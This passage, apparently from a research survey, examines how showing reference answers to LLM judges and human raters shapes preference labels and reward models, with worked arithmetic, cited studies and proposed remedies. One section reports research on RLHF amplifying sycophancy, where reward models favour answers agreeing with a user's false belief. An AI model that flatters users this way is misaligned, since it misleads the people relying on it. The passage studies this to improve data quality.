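Mathematicians particularly need judges that accept unfamiliar methods, and one simple precaution is to instruct them in the prompt to do so. A grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, describes the reference solution as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that matching it is enough but not required.

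Another precaution is to supply several references. *RefGrader* (2025) reports much better grading of competition proofs with a set of reference solutions than with a single grading step, although its method also added other steps. When Shi and colleagues took a majority vote over judgements using five different models' references, accuracy rose only from 81.4% to 82.3%. Extra references may help more on hard maths problems, which often have several distinct solutions, than on everyday prompts, to which five frontier models may well give much the same answer.

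Removing the reference altogether creates other problems. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that judges without a reference struggled to assess partial progress on problems they could not solve. Of the 20 cases with the largest disagreements in scores, 80% involved a polished proof with a fundamental logical error. A reference can therefore help keep style from swaying a judge, although it also creates a new way for style to mislead one.

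### Training on labels made with references

Shi and colleagues went on to train models on reference-guided labels. DeepSeek-V3 wrote answers to 60,000 prompts for about $40 in total. The team first trained Llama 3 8B to imitate these answers. The model then wrote five new answers to each prompt and judged all ten possible pairs of them, using DeepSeek-V3's answer as a reference. The answers with the best and worst average results formed a preference pair for further training with DPO. The team did the same with Qwen 2.5 7B.

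The table shows the resulting scores on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and then Arena-Hard.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the references only | 53.9, 42.2 | 48.8, 56.5 |
| Then labels made without references | 67.5, 53.8 | 65.1, 71.8 |
| Then labels made with references | 73.1, 58.7 | 70.0, 74.1 |
| Then labels from ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 73.9, 58.6 | 66.8, 72.2 |

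After imitation, most of the improvement came from training on the model's own labels, even without a reference. Showing the judge the reference added between 2.3 and 5.6 points, enough to match or beat a dedicated reward model. The gains were clearest in coding and maths. Choosing answers by their word overlap with the reference worked much less well, scoring 56.4 on AlpacaEval with Llama, so the judge's labels reflected more than shared wording.

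With references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the added benefit for Llama was 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the method does not depend on frontier-model references. But the large difference between the benchmarks also raises the question of what they measure. LLM judges produced both sets of scores, and the team did not ask people whether the trained models' answers were better.

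### When the strong model's answer is the opponent

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard score a model by how often an LLM judge prefers its answers to those of a fixed opponent, a version of GPT-4. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) call this opponent the reference model in *The Progress Illusion*. The judge evaluates the opponent's answers, so they are not reference answers in the sense used so far, but the choice of opponent also affects the results.

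If the opponent is far stronger than two models, it beats both every time, so both score zero even if one is clearly better than the other. To test how much this matters, the researchers used 55,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous models' answers. They ranked models by their wins against a single opponent and compared the result with the official ranking, which uses votes between all pairs of models.

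Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from .40 to .58 across ten opponents. If there are no ties, the two rankings put 70% to 79% of model pairs in the same order. Each single-opponent ranking used only a few thousand votes, so chance explains some of the mismatch. But the opponent with the most votes, an early GPT-4 Turbo, gave the worst match. Comparisons with it separated the best models well and the others poorly.

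The pattern was less clear for LLM judges. Xu and colleagues repeated AlpacaEval with 20 different opponents at four strength levels, and no level was reliably best. At every level, when models scored less than two points apart, their ranking was almost unrelated to the ranking by human votes (tau between −.01 and .14).

On the standard version of AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, tau was .87 across all models but .52 for models within five points of each other. On Arena-Hard, the figures were .77 and .33. Most of the gains that Shi and colleagues attribute to references are within about five points, so any one of them is weak evidence that people would prefer the resulting model. The four gains together are stronger evidence because they all went in the same direction.

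The same problem would affect a developer who includes a strong model's answer in every pair of candidates. Nearly every label would favour the strong model, so the data would contain little information about which of the weaker answers were better.

### From model judges to human raters

The effect of the opponent applies to people as well, since it appeared in human votes and follows from simple arithmetic. A correct reference probably matters for people too, since a model's wrong answers also misled some of the dermatology physicians. People should also find a small, plausible error harder to notice than an absurd one.

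Instructions may affect human raters as they did Shi and colleagues' model judges. A developer could tell raters to use the reference to check facts and to accept answers that take other approaches. But translation raters who were told to compare meaning still gave higher scores to translations that resembled the reference.

The effects are unlikely to be the same size in human raters. An LLM judge processes the reference and both answers in full every time, while a tired rater may read the reference and skim the answers, so superficial similarity to the reference could influence the rater more. When a reference was absurd, GPT-4o could also draw on a great deal of knowledge that a rater working outside their field would lack, although the rater might look up the fact or run the code.

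The advantage of human-written references may be partly specific to LLM judges. When models both write and judge the candidates, a human-written reference may be the only text the judge sees that does not share the models' habits. A human rater already brings a different perspective, so a reference written by a strong model could help a human rater more than it helps a similar model acting as judge.

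An LLM judge also retains nothing from one pair to the next, so testing one cannot reveal whether people who read many polished references come to reward that style even when no reference is shown.

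## How a reference's errors and style reach the reward model

Nobody appears to have traced the effect of a displayed reference answer from the rater's judgment to the trained reward model. Experiments have covered separate steps in that process, and some arithmetic can connect them. The calculations below use invented numbers to illustrate how wrong references and reference bias affect the labels, so the results are not estimates for any real dataset.

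### Wrong references and agreement filters

Suppose every pair has one better answer. A rater working alone picks it 70% of the time, and the reference favours it 90% of the time. The rater follows the reference on 60% of pairs and judges the rest alone. All of these events are independent.

When the reference is right, the rater picks the better answer with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. When it is wrong, the rater has to ignore it and also judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Overall accuracy is therefore

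$$0.9 \times 0.88 + 0.1 \times 0.28 = 0.82$$

The reference raises overall labelling accuracy from 70% to 82%. But on the 10% of pairs where the reference is wrong, accuracy falls from 70% to 28%, and those pairs produce 40% of all wrong labels (0.072 out of 0.18).

The table shows, in rounded numbers, what happens to 1,000 pairs when three raters label each pair and the developer keeps only those on which all three agree.

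| Outcome | Reference right (900 pairs) | Reference wrong (100 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| All three pick the better answer | 613 | 2 |
| All three pick the worse answer | 2 | 37 |
| Raters disagree, so the pair goes | 285 | 60 |

About 94% of the kept labels are correct. Of the roughly 39 remaining errors, 96% are on pairs with a wrong reference. The filter removes most of the raters' own mistakes but keeps those that all three took from the reference.

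Keeping only the labels on which three raters agree also makes the reward model more confident in the mistake. The training loss for a pair is lowest when the gap between the two scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds in the labels. Before filtering, 72% of the labels on the affected pairs favour the worse answer, which gives it a lead of ln(0.72/0.28), or 0.94. After filtering, 94% favour it, and the lead is 2.83. The gap triples because requiring three raters to agree cubes the odds.

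Wrong references do more damage when they have something in common. If they are scattered over unrelated prompts, the reward model has no pattern to learn, and correct labels on similar prompts counteract the wrong ones. But if the strong model keeps recommending an outdated dose of some drug, the reward model will easily learn to score the outdated dose above the current one.

The 60% matters a great deal to these results, as the next table shows. The other assumptions stay the same.

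| Chance of going along with the reference | One rater's accuracy | Pairs kept | Accuracy of kept labels | Remaining errors on pairs with a wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 37% | 92.7% | 10% |
| 30% | 76% | 48% | 95.5% | 61% |
| 60% | 82% | 65% | 94.1% | 96% |
| 90% | 88% | 90% | 91.1% | Over 99% |

A single rater's accuracy keeps rising with reliance on the reference, but the accuracy of the filtered labels peaks at around 30% reliance and eventually falls below its level with no reference. A developer who tested raters one at a time would wrongly conclude that more reliance is always better.

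The quality of the reference matters even more. With 60% reliance and a reference that is right 99% of the time, 99.2% of the kept labels are right, so a sufficiently strong model removes most of this problem. If the reference is no better than the raters, the figure falls to 81%. Raters may resist wrong references better than the calculation assumes. If they go along with wrong references only half as often as with right ones, 97.7% of the kept labels are right, though 90% of the remaining errors still come from pairs with a wrong reference. On the other hand, many raters probably also struggle with the questions that a strong model gets wrong. If unaided raters are right only half the time on those questions, with their overall accuracy still at 70%, then 92.3% of the kept labels are right.

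Nvidia's filter is less strict, since it can keep a pair by dropping a dissenting vote.

### When an LLM judge checks the labels

A consistency filter has a similar weakness if the model that checks the labels shares the reference's mistakes. In the first example, 82% of a single rater's labels are right. Suppose the filter keeps only the labels that match the verdict of an LLM judge, which is right 90% of the time, the same as the reference.

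| Judge's errors compared with the reference's | Accuracy of kept labels | Remaining errors on pairs with a wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 97.6% | 40% |
| Correlated at 0.25 | 96.0% | 74% |
| Identical | 91.7% | 100% |

The bottom row describes a developer who uses one model to write the references and again to check the labels. The middle row is closer to what happens with two different models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. They split that rate into a part due to each model's own error rate and a part due to the correlation between their errors:

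$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. For the models' written verdicts, ρ was about 0.25. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of claims would both be wrong on 1% of them if their errors were independent, and on 3.25% if ρ were 0.25. Judging a fixed claim is simpler than writing a reference, so the correlation for references could be higher or lower.

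### How often raters follow a wrong answer

Earlier experiments give some idea of realistic values for the 60%. If people are right with probability p on their own and go along with a wrong answer a fraction f of the time, their accuracy when the model is wrong is (1 − f)p. Dividing it by their accuracy without help gives 1 − f.

The table applies this to the fact-checking experiments by Si and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, and to the radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues. For the dermatology physicians, it gives the share of correct first answers that they abandoned when the model was wrong.

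| Task | Raters | When the model's view appeared | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking misleading claims | Crowd workers | Before judging | 29% |
| Checking a chatbot's sentences | Crowd workers | Before judging | 30% |
| Questions on skin disease | Physicians | After a first answer | 35% |
| Reading mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | Before judging | 45% |
| Reading mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | Before judging | 75% |

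Most of these are well below 60%, which suggests that the problem is smaller in many projects than in the first example. But even at 30%, most of the errors left after filtering would be in pairs with a wrong reference.

Experience clearly helped the radiologists. But the physicians and radiologists followed wrong advice at least as often as the crowd workers did, perhaps because the mammogram readers had first seen ten correct suggestions, while Jain and colleagues had warned their participants. The figures are too few and too mixed to show how much expertise protects a rater from wrong advice.

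The figures also all come from tasks with a right answer. The arithmetic above does not apply to matters of taste, because a condolence message can't be wrong in the way a sum can. Suggestions can still sway people on such tasks, as they did when Schroeder and colleagues' annotators chose themes for quotes. The developer then loses an accurate record of what people would have preferred without the suggestion.

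### When likeness counts as quality

A rater who reads both answers properly may still lean a little towards the one that resembles the reference. Adding one term to the Bradley–Terry formula represents that pull:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(q(A) - q(B) + \beta\,[s(A,R) - s(B,R)]\big)$$

R is the reference, q is an answer's quality as far as the rater can see it, and s is the answer's similarity to R, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical text. β sets the strength of the reference bias. When β is 0, the formula is the ordinary one.

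In the earlier Python example, answer A was the working loop and answer B was the broken one-liner that looked like the reference. A rater who barely programs might see A as only slightly better, say by 0.5. If A's likeness is 0.1 and B's is 0.9, A has a deficit of 0.8. Without reference bias, the rater picks A with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. With β = 1, the probability falls to σ(0.5 − 0.8) = σ(−0.3), or 43%, so the rater is more likely to pick the broken answer.

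A rater who sees a larger difference is harder to mislead. With a quality lead of 2, the same deficit lowers A's chance of being preferred from 88% to 77%. The bias therefore does the most harm on close calls and on pairs that the rater is not equipped to judge, which are also the pairs for which a developer is most likely to supply a reference.

The formula leaves out how a reference can help the rater see a difference in quality. If reading the reference raised A's visible lead from 0.5 to 1.5, A would win 67% of the time despite the bias, more often than with no reference. The formula also treats any effect of similarity beyond q as bias, which is right only if q measures quality accurately. A correct answer will often resemble a correct reference because both are correct.

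Adding more raters does not help if they all have the same bias. When each rater picks A 43% of the time, a majority of three picks it 39% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it only about 7% of the time. Without the bias, a majority of 101 would almost always have picked A.

### What a reward model learns without seeing the reference

The reward model scores an answer without the reference for that prompt, so it can't compare the two directly. But references written by one model share a style. They may all open with a one-sentence summary, use the same kinds of headings and end with an offer of further help. An answer in that style will resemble the reference on most prompts, and the reward model can detect the style from the answer alone.

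In effect, the reward model learns the average likeness to a reference for a given prompt and answer, and adds that to quality. Peculiarities of a single reference mostly act as noise. Suppose that 0.5 of A's deficit of 0.8 in likeness comes from the strong model's usual style and 0.3 from the wording of this particular reference. With β = 1, the style component cancels A's quality lead of 0.5, and the reward model scores the two answers about equally. A reward model that can predict what the strong model would have written for a given prompt could learn more than 0.5 of the deficit.

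Some developers would not mind a reward model that prefers the strong model's style. If the strong model writes the way users want, that preference is an easy way to teach good habits. It becomes a problem when an answer in a different style is better, as may have happened with the second human translation that WMT's raters scored beside a weaker one.

We can't tell from the labels how much of this taste is bias. In the example, the votes show only that A's total score is 0.3 below B's. That gap is consistent with A having a quality lead of 0.5 with β = 1, a lead of 0.1 with β = 0.5, or a quality deficit of 0.3 with no bias at all. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, proved a general version of this for DPO. Votes can show how much more one rater favours a feature than another does, but not how much all the raters favour it beyond its worth, because raising everyone's bias and lowering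 the feature's value by the same amount leaves the predicted votes unchanged. When each prompt has a single reference, this limit applies to likeness to that reference.

To see how a bias shared by raters affects DPO, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures with different names to existing answers and simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured women's names. DPO raised the share of answers the model signed with a woman's name from half to 96%. A method designed for disagreement between groups of raters removed at most 18% of such shifts, because a shared bias produces little disagreement.

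Training can turn even a small bias in the labels into a noticeable habit in the model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) made this argument about raters under stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Theirs is a hypothesis without data on actual raters, but the same algebra applies to raters who see a reference. If a fifth of the labels come from such raters, and the reference makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the answer in its style, then a 50% preference for that answer becomes 53%. The reward model fits that preference with a score gap of 0.12 between the two answers.

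Developers then train the language model to seek high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, a score gap of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured style by

$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, a common setting, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3. A model that used the style in 30% of its answers would end up using it in 59%. Real training usually stops short of this limit, and λ varies between projects. With λ = 1, the same gap would take the model only from 30% to 33%.

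*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested the direction of this effect on models that agree with a user's false belief. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, public reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected them. When the researchers generated several answers to each of those prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common as the number of answers grew. On the other prompts, it became rarer. The analysis also shows that a model that never or always uses a style has little room to change, so a reference's style should spread fastest in a model that already uses it some of the time.

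### How little biased data a reward model needs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, planted a style bias in training data and measured how much of it a reward model learned. They took preference pairs that GPT-4 had labelled and removed every pair containing a list. Then they added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had a list and the rejected answer was the same text without one. They tested the reward model on 200 pairs that also differed only in the list.

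The reward model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time without the added pairs, 71.5% when they made up 0.14% of the data, and 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. The same share of pairs with bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The cleaned dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% of it was at most about 500 pairs. Language models trained with the biased reward models then used more bold text and lists, and the effect was stronger when the reward model kept scoring new answers during training.

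A displayed reference would probably need to affect more of the data than this. The planted pairs differed only in the list and all favoured it, and the team had deleted the ordinary pairs that might have taught the reward model that lists are sometimes unhelpful. Labels from raters who had read a reference would be messier, because the responses would differ in style, accuracy and completeness at once. But a developer who shows a reference with every pair exposes all of the labels to its influence.

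Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models with no planted bias. They used GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that each exaggerated one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and compared which version people and the reward models preferred. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three people in 39.4% of cases. The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time.

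All four reward models had been trained on Skywork's earlier set of 80,000 pairs, so the researchers checked a sample of 2,500 for the same features. When only one answer in a pair used a list, that answer was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, which could train a reward model to score lists higher. They conclude that standard training magnifies slight patterns in the data.

In their own counts, however, the longer answer was chosen in only 46% of the sampled pairs that differed in length, yet the reward models still favoured length. That preference must have come from something else, perhaps the language models they were built on or qualities that tend to come with longer answers. So a reward model that favours a frontier model's style may not have learned to do so from raters who saw that model's answers. To show that it did, a developer would need to train a second reward model from the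 same starting point on labels from unaided raters.

Neither team showed raters a reference answer, but their results make it plausible that a reward model would learn a reference's style from the labels if the labels contain it. Skywork's later data suggests the labels may not contain it, since reward models trained with help from raters who could consult frontier models did much better on tests that penalise a preference for polished answers.

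### Matching the remedy to the error

Wrong references and a taste for likeness call for different remedies.

| Remedy | Against wrong references | Against a taste for likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Several references | Exposes mistakes that the models do not share | Weakens one model's habits, but not common ones |
| Showing the reference after a first judgement | Makes raters less likely to follow a mistake | Protects the first judgement, unless earlier references have already shaped the rater's taste |
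| An unaided control sample | Reveals changed labels, but needs an answer key to say which are worse | Measures how much the reference added |
| Recording what raters saw | Lets the developer find and relabel affected pairs | Lets the developer measure likeness |
| Correcting the reward model | Little use | Reduces features that the developer can name |

A second reference is useful when it contradicts the first, because the rater then knows that something needs checking. If both models are wrong 10% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.25, the second would contradict about two-thirds of the first one's mistakes. Choosing the second model from a different family may not raise that share much. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, two models from different families accepted the same false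 claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for two from the same family. With another type, the figures were 8.9% and 8.4%, so using different families gave no advantage, and the accuracy of each model mattered more.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. It also found that two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

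A vote among references is therefore less reliable than it sounds. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote must explain some of that gap, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly. Raters may do better by looking at where the references disagree than by counting votes.

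Showing the reference late has the best experimental support of these remedies. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the AI recommendations were deliberately misleading. When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who recorded their own choice before seeing it finished with the answer experts had designated as best 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. Those who saw it first copied the misleading plan and reason in full 46.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for those who recorded their own choice first.

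When the recommendation was good, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%. The difference was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out that judging first meaningfully lowers accuracy in these cases. Strong references would be right far more than half the time, so even a small loss of accuracy on the good ones could outweigh the protection against the bad ones. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found the same protective effect in mock criminal cases, where wrong AI assessments lowered accuracy most when people saw them before judging. In the first of its two experiments, each person saw only one wrong assessment.

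A late reveal keeps a pair's reference from influencing the rater's first judgement of that pair, but a rater on their fiftieth pair has already read 49 references, which may have slowly changed their taste. To detect such a change, the developer needs an unaided control sample, in which separate people who have seen no references label randomly chosen pairs.

Detecting a small bias toward the reference takes a fairly large sample. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often raters choose the more reference-like answer, the developer needs just under 400 labels made with the reference and as many made without it. Detecting a rise from 50% to 53% takes about 4,350 of each. These numbers increase if raters supply several labels each, because labels from the same person tend to be alike. With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of only 0.02 between them, the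 numbers nearly double.

The control sample also fills the gap in Ferrara and colleagues' proof. Votes show differences between raters, so raters who never saw a reference can serve as a baseline for those who did, provided the two groups judge some of the same pairs. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgements from raters known to be unbiased.

Unaided labels are a good standard for matters of taste but often a poor one for facts. In the first example, unaided raters were right 70% of the time and aided raters 82%, so adjusting the aided labels towards the unaided ones would have made them less accurate. For checkable prompts, the developer also needs correct labels for some of the pairs. The bias is easiest to measure on pairs whose answers are equally correct and differ mainly in how closely they resemble the reference.

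Corrections inside the reward model can help with style. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to give separate scores for quality and formatting, then ignored the formatting score after training. This cut its preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss on a standard test. Deleting every pair that contained either feature also worked, but it removed 57% of the data and made the reward model worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature, which lowered disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% on average but raised it slightly for lists and flattery. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the reward from a written list of criteria, which makes a reward model less able to learn a bias that no criterion describes. None of these methods would detect a factual error in a reference,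 such as a wrong drug dose.

Such corrections for likeness require the reference. A developer who has stored it can include the β term during training and drop it afterwards. The developer can also estimate β directly by showing different raters different references for the same pair of answers, much as Fomicheva and Specia did with translations. Suppose 43% of raters pick the Python loop when shown a one-line reference, and 67% pick it when shown a reference that uses a loop. The answers are the same in both cases, so their quality cannot explain the change. Both references have to be correct, or the comparison will mix the effect of likeness with the effect of errors in the reference.

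The record should therefore include the reference's text, the model and version that wrote it, when it appeared on the screen, and the rater's label before and after seeing it. If raters can consult a model themselves, the software would also need to save their questions and the model's replies.
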